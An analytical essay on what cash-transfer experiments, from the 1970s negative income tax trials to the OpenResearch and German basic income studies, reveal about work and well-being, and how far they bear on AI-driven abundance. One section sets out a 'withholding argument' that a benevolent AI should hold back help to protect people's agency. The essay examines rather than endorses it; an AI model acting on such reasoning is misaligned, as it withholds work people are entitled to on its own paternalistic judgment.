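# Does evidence from cash transfers tell us what unlimited AI help would do to people?

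## The question, and the argument it bears on

An unconditional cash transfer is money that a government, charity or research team pays people, once or regularly, without requiring them to work or spend it in a particular way. Economists have tested such payments for more than half a century, usually by giving money to some people and comparing them with similar people who got little or none. Most of these trials found that recipients kept working and did not come to depend on the money.

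That finding now comes up in the debate about artificial intelligence. Suppose AI systems could supply whatever people need and do every job more cheaply than a person can. Would people still set themselves things to do if they no longer had to do anything? The cash trials are the nearest large body of experimental evidence, though most of the researchers who ran them were studying poverty.

### Cash trials in the debate about AI and jobs

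The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), a report from an American group that campaigns for guaranteed income, counts more than 250 pilots of such payments in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reprints the abstract of a paper that pools 115 studies of 72 cash programs in poorer countries. On average, recipients worked more, and their income, food security and psychological well-being rose.

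Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experiments on poverty, discussed guaranteed income and the will to work in the Wall Street Journal in September 2025. Advocates also cite the cash transfer trials on this question. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026), a news item for the Basic Income Earth Network, opens with the 87,000 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI between January and May 2026. It then offers a pilot in Stockton, California, and Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents as evidence that unconditional payments do not discourage work. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) offers the American OpenResearch trial as evidence of the same, where recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group.

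Much of the interest comes from the heads of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed "mechanisms such as universal basic income" in case AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* considers three scenarios. At 5 percent unemployment, the company recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance, and at 10 percent it would expand unemployment insurance. It raises basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, alongside public wealth funds and shared equity, and says it is less certain of the right answers there.

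*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's forecast that work will be optional in under 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income". Musk has been inconsistent about jobs, however, and said in September that they would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has become less enthusiastic about plain cash. In May, he said that fixed payments alone would not be enough and that people should own a stake in AI, perhaps a share of computing capacity (Knight, 2026). In August, he also rejected Musk's claim that money will be irrelevant by 2036 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*).

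Some who favor basic income would rather keep it separate from AI. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* cites Oshan Jarow of Vox, who warned that Silicon Valley's support for basic income could disappear if mass unemployment never comes.

The San Francisco Bay Area, home to many of these companies, has had a large share of the pilots. Governments and donors such as Google put more than $65 million into them between 2019 and 2025, and at least 10,000 people received some cash, according to the Economic Security Project's *In the Media*. In October 2026 the New York Times published the results of a year spent following recipients in pilots with Google funding, which paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, one of the reporters, described some of the recipients in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One of them, Ms. Weeks, was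 raising a toddler in Santa Cruz and attending community college. Within three months of the first payment she was also supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in and were sleeping on her couch and an air mattress. Other families took their children to an amusement park for the first time, or ordered whatever they liked at a restaurant.

Tan thought such things made all the difference to these people for the year, and noted that they do not show up in economic data. They are evidence about hardship, but they do not measure how much anyone worked, and everyone involved knew the money would stop.

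Other pilots in the region are small but have a firmer design. Business Insider's *Google is co-funding a guaranteed basic income trial* (2024) describes one that gives 225 families $1,000 a month for 12 months, and a comparison group of 225 families $50 a month, to test whether the cash helps families find lasting housing. Destination: Home's *Guaranteed Income* describes another, which pays $1,000 a month for two years to 150 families in Santa Clara County who are homeless or close to it. The region's pilots selected people by income, housing status, family composition, race or gender, so even here nobody has tried a universal payment.

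### The withholding argument

The same evidence bears on a less familiar question, about how an AI should behave. Imagine an AI that could supply anything people asked for, and whose designers had built it to act for people's good. Should it supply everything? The withholding argument is a case for saying no:

1. Unlimited help lowers people's effort and their agency, meaning their ability and disposition to set their own aims and act on them.
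2. That loss is worse than the hardship the help would remove.
3. The AI has no better way to prevent the loss than to hold back help.

So a benevolent AI should hold back some help. A parent who lets a child struggle with shoelaces reasons similarly. The fear is that people will become dependent, meaning that they lose the ability or the will to do without the help, or can't safely refuse it.

Cash trials can test only the premise that help lowers effort and agency. They also measure some of the hardship that money removes, and the pooled studies from poorer countries found better-fed households and taller children. But the second premise weighs that relief against a loss of agency, and no experiment can settle how much a month without hunger is worth compared with a lost ambition, because that is a value judgment.

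The third premise compares withholding help with its alternatives, which the trials did not include. The pilot Business Insider described compared $1,000 a month with $50 a month. That design can show what more money does, but not how people would fare with an AI that gave full help and also taught them, or one that let them set their own limits on its help.

If generous help leaves effort and agency intact, the withholding argument therefore fails at its first step. Showing that generous help erodes them would not be enough to establish the argument, because its other two premises require separate support.

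A further complication with the first premise is that effort and agency are different, and trials mostly measure one form of effort, hours of paid work. Someone in Ms. Weeks's position who dropped a shift to attend class would count as working less, even though she was pursuing an aim of her own more actively than before. People can also keep working the same hours in a job they would leave at once if they could. Whether hours fall slightly or hold steady is therefore only weak evidence of whether people have lost agency.

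### What it would mean for labor to stop mattering

Economists track the importance of work through the labor share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people as pay. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model how that share could go to zero. Their economy has three inputs: physical capital K (buildings and machines, including chips and robots), human cognitive work H, and AI. Human work and AI combine into one supply of thinking and instruction, S, and production needs both S and K. In the example the model uses, the combination takes this form:

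S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω (omega) measures how well AI can replace people. When ω is negative, AI and people need each other, as a truck and a driver do. When ω is above 0 and at most 1, AI can do every essential task alone.

People's share of income depends heavily on ω. Suppose human work and AI have equal weights, and the quantity of AI grows to 99 times the quantity of human work. If each earns what it contributes, people collect 99 percent of what the economy pays for S at ω = −1, because they are the scarce ingredient, but only 1 percent at ω = 1. As AI keeps growing with ω = 1, the labor share and the share that goes to AI software both tend to zero. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the chips and robots that run the software, because that hardware is scarce while software is plentiful.

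Labor's share of income could shrink toward zero without wages falling. If output grew a hundredfold while total pay stayed the same, the labor share would fall to a hundredth of its old level, but workers could buy as much as before. The stronger claim, that human labor would have almost no market value, depends on a point that Growiec and colleagues take from earlier work, that a person whose job machines can do entirely will earn only what it costs a machine to do it. Once an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for ten cents, no client will pay a bookkeeper more than that, and the price drops again with each cheaper AI. From here on, "abundance" means the state at the end of this process, in which AI supplies goods and services so cheaply that people need no wage and their labor is worth almost nothing on the market.

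Economists dispute whether it will happen. Growiec and colleagues describe two alternatives to their own scenario. In one, AI remains a tool and human thinking remains the bottleneck. In the other, AI fully automates some essential tasks, and people move into the remaining ones, where their labor is scarce and well paid. In both, the labor share of income holds up in the long run. Even under full automation, manual workers might do well for a time if robots arrive later than software. The paper also attributes AI's modest economic effects outside a few uses to slow adoption and reorganization, and contrasts its scenario with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology".

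Governments have wanted to know whether cash recipients work fewer hours, because fewer hours mean less output and less tax. Growiec and colleagues address this concern when they cite the pilots as showing limited harm to labor supply, in the same passage where they say that near-full automation may make some form of basic income necessary. But under full automation, machines would produce the output whether people worked or not, so this concern would disappear. Any remaining worry would be about the people themselves, which is the worry behind the withholding argument.

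### From the trials to abundance

A result has external validity if it also holds outside the setting where it was found. A cake recipe that was tested properly, but only at sea level, can work there every time and still fail in a mountain town, where the thinner air makes the batter rise too fast.

Two terms from labor economics help show where the cash trials might fail in the same way. The income effect is the change in how much people work because they are richer, with the wage unchanged. For example, a nurse who inherits a paid-off house gives up Saturday shifts, although the hospital pays the same for them. The substitution effect is the change in how much people work because an extra hour earns more or less than before. For example, the hospital halves its Saturday rate, and a nurse who has inherited nothing decides to stay home on Saturdays.

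An unconditional cash transfer doesn't change a person's wage, so trials of these transfers mainly measure an income effect. Unlimited AI help would have a much larger income effect and would also push wages toward zero. Both changes would reduce paid work, so the trials probably understate how far it would shrink. The change in overall effort is harder to predict, because people may spend the freed hours studying, raising children or gardening.

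Abundance differs from the typical trial in five ways:

1. The size of the support. American programs usually pay between $500 and $1,200 a month, by Destination: Home's account. Spread over the hours of a full-time job, $1,000 a month comes to less than $6 an hour. Abundance would cover everything that a wage now buys.
2. Its duration. The Bay Area payments end after a year or two, and anyone who leaves a job in the meantime will need another one.
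3. How many people receive it. Payments to a few hundred families leave local rents and wages where they were, along with the general expectation that adults have jobs. If everyone stopped needing a wage, all of these could move.
4. Whether work pays. A trial recipient who takes an extra shift keeps the cash and earns the wage on top. Under abundance the shift would bring in almost nothing.
5. Whether the help is money or the finished task. Ms. Weeks still had to house two relatives and do her own coursework. An AI could find the apartment and write the essay. Altman's share of computing capacity would fall somewhere in between.

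These gaps may have opposing effects, so we can't simply scale up the trial results. A permanent income might lead people to quit their jobs, or it might let them start a long training program that a one-year payment couldn't support. If everyone were idle, people might feel less ashamed of not working, but they might also have fewer colleagues and less reason to get up.

No real case closes all five gaps, but the cases can be roughly ranked by how many they close. The American income experiments that began in the late 1960s and the recent three-year trials rank lowest. They made temporary payments to scattered households. The Kenyan villages where every adult receives money for twelve years come closer on duration and reach. Some lottery winners have an income for life, and Alaskans have a small one for as long as they stay. A refugee camp and an Austrian village whose factory had closed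 had hardly any paid work. Retirees and the citizens of rich Gulf states can often live without a market wage. Experiments on AI assistance don't fit this ranking. They close the gap between money and the finished task, which no cash program does, but they are short and their subjects still live in an economy where work pays.

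## The negative income tax experiments and the problem of temporary payments

In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which coordinated President Johnson's antipoverty programs, proposed replacing several kinds of welfare with a guaranteed income. Opponents in Congress feared that many able-bodied people would quit their jobs or cut their hours, so the agency planned a trial in New Jersey. According to *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, agency officials were convinced that the plan would become law if the trial showed that people kept working. Three more American experiments followed, and Canada ran one in Manitoba. The four American experiments enrolled 8,750 families and cost about $110 million, of which $30 million went to the families as benefits.

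All of them tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum sum and shrinks the payment as the family earns more. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, gives the formula:

B = G − tY

Here B is the payment, G is the guarantee, Y is the family's income, and t is the share of each earned dollar that the plan takes back. On average, the guarantee was close to the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977, and t was one half. Families didn't have to work to qualify, so a family with no earnings would get the full $6,191. If it earned $4,000, the payment would fall by $2,000 to $4,191, and the family would have $8,191 in total.

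Unlike a plain cash transfer, these plans halved what people gained from an extra hour of work, so they had a substitution effect as well as an income effect. In that one respect, they were more like abundance than most later trials were.

The New Jersey experiment, which also had a site in Pennsylvania, enrolled poor two-parent families from declining cities. A second experiment covered rural Iowa and North Carolina, and a third enrolled Black families in Gary, Indiana, most headed by single mothers. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled 4,800 white, Black and Hispanic families, some with incomes around three times the poverty line. In each place, researchers assigned some families to a negative income tax plan and others to a comparison group.

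### How much less people worked

Recipients worked less. Burtless's *The Work Response* averages the results of the four American experiments. Husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year than husbands in the comparison groups, a drop of 7 percent, or about three weeks of full-time work. Wives worked 93 fewer hours and single mothers 133 fewer. Both drops were 17 percent, a larger share than for husbands because the women had been working far fewer hours to begin with. In Seattle and Denver, where the plans were the most generous, the drops were about 9 percent for husbands, 18 percent for wives and 14 percent for single mothers.

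Few husbands shortened their work week. Moffitt writes that most men did not respond, and that average hours fell because a small number stayed out of work longer between jobs. In Gary, the steel industry laid off many workers early in the experiment, and recipients then went back to work more slowly than the comparison group. School attendance rose among young workers in some of the data. A longer job search or another year of school could have led to better pay later, but no such gain appeared during the experiments.

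Some of the reported drop in work came from families hiding earnings to get larger payments, which the comparison families had no reason to do. When researchers corrected for this in Gary, the fall in single mothers' hours shrank from 28 percent to about 9 percent. In Seattle and Denver, the drop in wives' earnings almost vanished when Burtless's colleagues used unemployment insurance records instead of the families' own reports.

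The newest reassessment supports the opposite conclusion. For *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) went back to the paper files of the Manitoba experiment and restored the many New Jersey families whom the original analysts had dropped. They estimate that work fell by 17 to 36 percent among women in two-parent families in Denver, New Jersey and Manitoba, depending on the site and the measure, and by 6 to 10 percent among men in Denver, Manitoba and the Pennsylvania site. They also found that the Seattle and Gary groups had differed before any payments began, so random assignment seems to have failed there.

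So the drop in paid work was probably real and, for wives, may have been large, but it doesn't by itself show that people lost agency. In the Manitoba files, Riddell and Riddell found that couples with the guarantee reported more happiness and more satisfaction with their marriages. The women took part in more social activities and were happier with how the couple divided the housework. These findings don't suggest that people became passive, though they rely on what couples told interviewers.

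Other evidence is less reassuring. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song matched the Seattle and Denver participants to Social Security records. After the payments ended, adults who had received them earned $1,800 a year less than the comparison group and applied for disability benefits more often. People who had received payments for three years also ended up in jobs that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language, according to the paper's online appendix (Price and Song, 2025).

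Supporters of the withholding argument could cite this as lasting damage from temporary help. The money may have weakened people's will to work, or time away from work may have left them with less experience and set back their careers. The appendix compares recipients' answers with the comparison group's on 16 survey questions about work, such as whether heads of household have a moral obligation to work full-time. The ten questions put to women showed no detectable difference. Only one of the six put to men did, with recipients slightly more likely to agree that a man who passes up full-time work loses his family's respect. These results favor the explanation that people lost experience rather than the will to work, although the men answered less than a year after joining, on average, and attitudes may change more slowly than that. Lost experience would matter much less in an economy where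 nobody's experience earned a wage.

### Metcalf's argument

Most of the families knew from the start that the money would stop after three years. In *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*, Metcalf (1971) asked what an otherwise perfect trial of this kind could reveal about a permanent program. He concluded that it would mismeasure both the income effect and the substitution effect, in opposite directions, a result the American Economic Review published in 1973.

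Metcalf imagines a household that plans over its whole life. In each three-year period, it chooses how much to spend and how much time to take off work. It can save or borrow between periods, so only its total lifetime income limits its choices.

If this household joins a three-year plan that takes back half of what it earns, a worker on $10 an hour gives up only $5 by taking an hour off. When the plan ends, the same hour off will cost $10 again. Anyone who hopes to take a few months off at some point, perhaps to look after a parent, has a reason to do it during the plan. Burtless calls this a "sale on leisure". Under a permanent plan, an hour off would still cost $5 in later years, so there would be no reason to hurry. A temporary trial therefore exaggerates the substitution effect.

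Three-year trials understate the income effect of lasting payments because they add little to a lifetime's income. The recent American trial by OpenResearch paid $12,000 a year for three years. At 3 percent interest, with the first payment due in a year, the three payments are worth about $11,650, $11,310 and $10,980 today, or roughly $33,900 in all. A household that spread this sum evenly over forty years could spend an extra $1,470 a year. If the payments continued for all forty years, it could spend an extra $12,000 a year, about eight times as much.

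The same arithmetic works for other promises:

| Length of the promise | Value today | Extra spending per year over 40 years | Share of the lifelong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33,900 | $1,470 | 12% |
| 5 years | $55,000 | $2,380 | 20% |
| 20 years | $178,500 | $7,720 | 64% |
| 40 years | $277,400 | $12,000 | 100% |

Metcalf puts this in a general formula. The income effect of a permanent plan is (1 + R) times the effect of a temporary one, where

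R = (1 − (1 + r)^(1 − N)) / r

N is the number of three-year periods the household has ahead of it, and r is the interest rate over three years. R is the value today of all the later payments for each dollar paid in the first period. For the forty-year example, 1 + R is about 8.2. If a trial found that people worked one hour a week less because they were richer, a permanent payment of the same size would lower their work by about eight hours a week, assuming the response grew in proportion. Metcalf's formulas are exact only for small changes, so the eight-hour figure is a rough estimate.

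Duration bias is the error of treating the response to a temporary payment as the response to a permanent one. For a negative income tax, we can't predict the direction of the error from theory, because a temporary trial exaggerates the substitution effect but understates the income effect. Plain cash payments have no substitution effect, as Corinth and Mayhew note in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), so only the understated income effect remains. On Metcalf's model, the recent three-year cash trials should therefore understate how much people would cut back on work if they had an income for life.

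The difference between the effects of temporary and permanent payments depends on how far ahead people plan. Metcalf warned that poor households may be unable to borrow, may adjust slowly, and may not be sure when the payments will end. A family that is behind on the rent can't spread $36,000 over forty years, and it will probably spend each payment as it arrives. While the money lasts, such a family may behave much as it would with a permanent income. The difference is also smaller for households that discount the future heavily. With a thirty-year horizon, Metcalf's multiplier is 3.8 if the household discounts the future by 10 percent a year, and 2.4 if it discounts by 20 percent. The factor of eight applies to a patient household with easy access to savings and credit, which is not a good description of the people in these trials.

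### Families promised three, five and twenty years

The organizers in Seattle and Denver could check some of this because they promised families payments for different lengths of time. By Burtless's count, 71 percent of the families were promised three years of payments, 25 percent five years and 4 percent twenty years.

At first the five-year families seemed to confirm that short trials understate the response. Husbands with a five-year promise cut their hours by 13 percent in the third and fourth years, about twice the drop among three-year husbands in their second year. The drop among five-year wives reached 27 percent. Part of the difference came from having more time to adjust, since analysts estimated that wives took 3.6 years to make 90 percent of their eventual change. But husbands and wives with the longer promise also responded more than those with the shorter one at the same point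 in the experiment. There were also signs that people took more time off because the plan temporarily reduced the earnings they lost by doing so, as three-year participants reacted more strongly than five-year participants to the share of earnings that the plan took back.

A later analysis weakened the evidence for that gap between the groups. About 60 percent of the households were also part of a job training experiment, and the original analysts made strong assumptions about how training affected people's work. When Stephens (2007) relaxed those assumptions in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences*, the difference between men in the three-year and five-year groups fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, and the difference for women almost disappeared.

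Stephens regards the new results as mostly consistent with the standard model, in which people plan their work over a lifetime. For a household that plans this way, extending the payments from three years to five raises their value from 12 to 20 percent of a lifelong payment, as the table above shows, so we would expect only a small difference in hours. Most of the gap between a five-year payment and a permanent income remains untested.

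A twenty-year guarantee would have been much closer to a permanent one. In the middle of the experiment, the organizers told about 150 Denver families that they would have the guarantee for twenty years. Robins (1984) studied these families in *The labor supply response of twenty-year families* and, according to Price and Song, found few significant differences between them and the other families in the experiment.

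This result is only weak evidence that a long promise changes little. An average over 150 families is more than five times as uncertain as one over 4,800, if their hours vary equally, so a substantial extra drop in work could easily have gone undetected. The promise also came partway through, after some families had probably left the experiment, and the families who received it may already have differed from the rest. The government then stopped the payments well short of twenty years, so any family that had doubted the promise and kept its jobs to be safe was right to do so. A later trial in Kenya compared short and long promises more directly.

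### How the results reached the public

Researchers knew about most of these problems at the time and listed them in their reports. Widerquist, a political theorist and economist, argues in *The Devil's in the Caveats* that such lists do very little good. He compares a policy question to a jigsaw puzzle scattered across the floor of a dark, locked room. An experiment shines a light through one window, and researchers map the pieces they can see. Voters and politicians want to see the whole picture, and they tend to mistake this partial map for it. He cites a December 2016 headline in MIT Technology Review announcing that the world would find out in 2017 whether a basic income makes sense, though none of the trials then in preparation planned to publish findings that year.

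Widerquist doesn't think clearer caveats would solve this. He wants researchers to start from the public's questions and explain how much a finding helps answer them.

The history of these experiments gives him plenty of support. In 1978, while Congress was considering President Carter's welfare bill, interim results from Seattle and Denver suggested that some of the plans had raised couples' breakup rate by about 44 percent. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024) describes the resulting furor in Congress and the press. Yet GAO noted in 1981 that the finding came from only one of the four experiments, and *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, an overview of a later conference, reports that reanalysis did not consistently support it. Riddell and Riddell attribute it entirely to Seattle, where the groups being compared had differed from the start.

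Supporters of a guaranteed income have made the same kind of mistake. Riddell and Riddell quote a magazine article that called the Manitoba experiment a "staggering success" because men's working hours had fallen by only one percent. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the data used in the only published study of how much two-parent families in the experiment worked, and their own estimate of the fall in men's hours is several times larger.

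The case for running such experiments anyway is that the earlier method gave much less consistent estimates. Before the experiments, economists had to compare people who happened to have different incomes and wages. Burtless collected 26 estimates made this way for American men. On average, a 1 percent rise in income went with 0.39 percent less work, but the estimates typically differed from that average by about 0.34. The 21 estimates from the experiments averaged 0.08 and varied by less than 0.1.

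That was enough to make some claims very hard to defend. In 1984, two economists calculated that giving the poor one more dollar would cost everyone else $9.51, mostly because both groups would work less. Burtless's figures from the experiments put the cost below $1.89.

Burtless applies the same reasoning to the experiments' limited duration. Critics had said that the experiments greatly understated how much people would cut back on work under a permanent program. He weighed the understated income effect against the substitution effect and hidden earnings, which biased the results the other way, and judged that the experiments probably understated the long-run response to a modest plan by no more than a third. That limit is useful to a government considering a guarantee near the poverty line, but much less useful for predicting what people would do with a lifelong income that covered everything.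 The experiments offered nothing close to that, and every family in them could still raise its income by working.

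## Three years of monthly cash in the United States and Germany

Unlike the income experiments, two recent trials paid cash that did not shrink as people earned more. In the United States, two nonprofits working with the research group OpenResearch paid low-income adults $1,000 a month. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid people who lived alone 1,200 euros a month. Both programs ran for three years and enrolled people aged 21 to 40.

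### The OpenResearch trial

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago. Most had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50. The average household had three members and an income of $29,900, so the larger payment raised its income by about 40 percent. At the start, 58 percent of participants had a job.

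In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' income, excluding the transfer, was about $1,800 a year (5 percent) lower than the comparison group's. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, as did their partners, roughly. For every dollar of transfer, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

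The estimated drop in employment depends on the data source. It is 2.3 percentage points in participants' survey answers, 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, and 4.1 points when the two are combined. Employers' reports miss some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such work.

As in the earlier experiments, the average drop in work reflects a larger change among fewer people. Most of the drop came from people who had no job, and few recipients kept a job but worked a shorter week. Many low-wage jobs don't let workers choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of those with a job wanted more or fewer hours than they had. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients.

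Participants also recorded how they spent their time in diaries on a phone app, and leisure increased the most. The diaries and surveys ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

Vivalt and colleagues compared jobs on 35 measures, from pay and benefits to how fairly the boss behaved, and found no improvement, although advocates had hoped that cash would let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but they didn't start significantly more businesses. They didn't earn significantly more degrees either, though those in their twenties may have studied a little more.

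In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and in a better mood than the comparison group. Most of that gain was gone by the second year, so a one-year pilot would have found only the improvement. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues compare this pattern to the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to better circumstances.

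OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes to work reports that the money made people value work slightly more. Recipients scored 2 percent higher on an index of how far participants agreed with statements about the importance of work. They were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The trial's paper on politics, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found that their political preferences otherwise stayed largely the same.

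Interviews suggest how this could happen. When the trial began, Kenzie, a mother of four in Illinois, was living with her parents and earning money by painting murals and customizing tennis shoes. She felt guilty about not supporting herself. The payments helped her take a professional class and qualify for an insurance license, and by the end of the trial she had a formal job. She credited her own hard work as well as the money, and said her ex-husband would have done nothing good with the same opportunity.

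OpenResearch concludes that recipients did not value work less, but worked less because the money let them choose work that fitted their goals and their families' needs. The attitude scores support the claim that they did not value work less. The explanation about choice is harder to reconcile with the finding that recipients as a group had no better jobs and spent no more time on childcare. Kenzie's pride also came from getting a job, and she could not get one in an economy that had no use for her labor.

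### The German trial

More than two million people applied to take part in Germany. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) sorted eligible applicants into groups of 32 people similar in income, health, political views and other respects, then randomly drew two from each group to receive the money. One extra draw brought the total to 107 recipients, whom they compared with 1,580 people who received only small rewards for answering surveys. The program paid 122 people in all, with money from about 140,000 private donors, according to the *Basic Income Pilot Project* page of DIW Berlin, an economics institute that helped run the trial.

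Applicants had to live alone and take home between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month. The payment raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 percent. The lower income limit was just below the German poverty line in 2021, so a recipient could have quit work and lived near that line for three years on the payment alone.

Hardly any of the German recipients seem to have stopped working. Social security records show that the change in the share with a job differed from the comparison group's by only 0.3 percentage points. But with only 107 people, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the study can't rule out a drop as large as the American one of 4.1 points.

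The German recipients also worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, almost the same as the American survey figure, although the sample was so small that the difference could be chance. Some appear to have moved from full-time to part-time jobs. Recipients also sent fewer applications to other employers and showed no sign of moving to more pleasant, lower-paid jobs, as Bernhard and colleagues had expected them to. The two trials' results on work are statistically compatible, although they are often described as a drop in the United States and no drop in Germany.

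In Germany, the monthly payments improved people's well-being. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. During the program, mental health rose by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and the sense that life has a purpose by 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.43 moves a person from the middle of the group to above two-thirds of it. Eighteen months after the last payment, nearly all of the overall gain remained. The gain in satisfaction with income, however, had halved by the end of the program.

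All of these results rest on what people reported about themselves. Their answers could be biased, because the charity that paid the recipients campaigns for basic income and people in the comparison group knew they had missed out on 43,200 euros. Bohmann and colleagues found that recipients did not support a basic income any more strongly than the comparison group, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating to help the cause. Mental health in the comparison group stayed flat, so disappointment can't explain the gap in mental health.

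The result for purpose is weaker. About half of that gap came from a decline in the comparison group. Recipients also started with a slightly lower sense of purpose, and their gain is only marginally significant without an adjustment for this. This measure will matter most to people who fear that generous help would leave lives empty. It shows no harm, but it is weak evidence of a benefit.

### Why well-being rose in one trial and not in the other

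The American data rule out a lasting gain in mental health of 0.03 standard deviations or more, which is a tenth of the German gain. Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is control over the money. An American recipient typically shared $1,000 with two other people, often children. A German recipient had 1,200 euros to themselves, and used it to travel more, go out more, and give more to family, friends and charity. The German recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, while the Americans' time with other people barely changed.

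Germans also had near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they had to spend less of the payment on emergencies. The German participants were better off to begin with, too. Ninety-four percent were working for pay, and their savings exceeded their debts on average. In the American sample, 22 percent were single mothers.

Bohmann and colleagues offer a second, weaker explanation. They suggest that the Americans who left work may have lost the social contact, status and daily structure that a job provides, canceling out the benefit of the money. But only about 4 in 100 recipients were out of work because of the payments. For their losses to cancel an average gain of 0.38 standard deviations, the size of the overall German effect, each of them would have had to fall by about nine standard deviations, and hardly anyone is that far from the average on any psychological scale.

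How people joined may also matter. The Germans had applied to a widely publicized basic income trial, and about half favored the policy. Many may have had plans for the money. Most of the Americans had answered a letter that promised as little as $50.

None of these explanations has been properly tested, because neither trial randomly assigned people to live alone or to have health insurance. Paying each adult in a shared household separately could show whether control over the money matters.

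### Recipients who spent the money as it came

How people used the money also matters for duration bias, because the usual correction assumes that people spread a windfall over their whole lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients who did this would have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group.

The recipients' savings hardly grew, and their debts rose a little. In surveys they reported spending only $284 a month more than the comparison group, but surveys routinely miss much of what people spend. After allowing for that and for the income recipients gave up by working less, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the households used up nearly all the money as it came in.

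This weakens the case for a correction as large as Metcalf's factor of eight. The American recipients seem to have reacted to almost the full $1,000, so a permanent payment would not make them feel eight times richer. The German recipients saved more than a third of their payments. By the same reasoning, a permanent payment would have let them spend about 50% more, and their response might have grown in proportion.

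But a permanent income could reduce work in another way. Someone who will need a job again in 2023 has good reason not to leave one in 2021. The American recipients seemed to plan for the end of the payments. The employment gap grew during the program and then narrowed in its last months, and recipients did more to look for work in the final year. With no end date, the gap might have kept growing, and three years of data can't show how far.

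### The dispute over the American pilots

American cities, charities and researchers started at least 122 cash pilots between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, collected the results. Only 30 of the pilots assigned the money at random and published its effect on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points across those 30 pilots, but lowered it by 3.2 points across the four that paid at least 500 people.

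Much of this conflict is noise. The 30 estimates range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and half of these pilots paid 151 people or fewer. In a pilot of that size, with a comparison group of similar size and about half the participants employed, chance alone can shift the measured effect by about 11 points in either direction, so an effect as large as OpenResearch's would be too small to detect. The simple average also gives a pilot that paid 110 people in Birmingham, Alabama, the same weight as one that paid 3,202 in Los Angeles.

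Dropouts also make the pilots' results less reliable. In the 26 pilots where Corinth and Mayhew could measure dropout, an average of 37 percent of participants were missing from the final results. If recipients who lost their jobs were more likely to skip a later survey than people in the comparison group who lost theirs, the pilot would make cash look better for employment than it was. The bias could equally run the other way.

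Large pilots have this problem too. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55 percent of its sample. Another of the four large pilots, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid people for less than a year during the pandemic and found almost no effect. OpenResearch had a large sample and very few dropouts, so its drop of 4.1 points deserves more weight than the average of the 30.

To compare pilots that paid different amounts, Corinth and Mayhew calculate an income elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. In the OpenResearch trial, employment fell by 4.1 percentage points from a starting level of 58 percent, a drop of about 7 percent, while income rose by 40 percent, so the elasticity is −0.18. The average for the four largest pilots is also −0.18. At that elasticity, a 10 percent rise in income goes with a fall of about 1.8 percent in the number of people employed.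 Earlier reviews of research on income and work had mostly put the elasticity between 0 and −0.12.

Campaigners read the pilots differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 of them and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programs with relevant findings. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 percent during the pilot.

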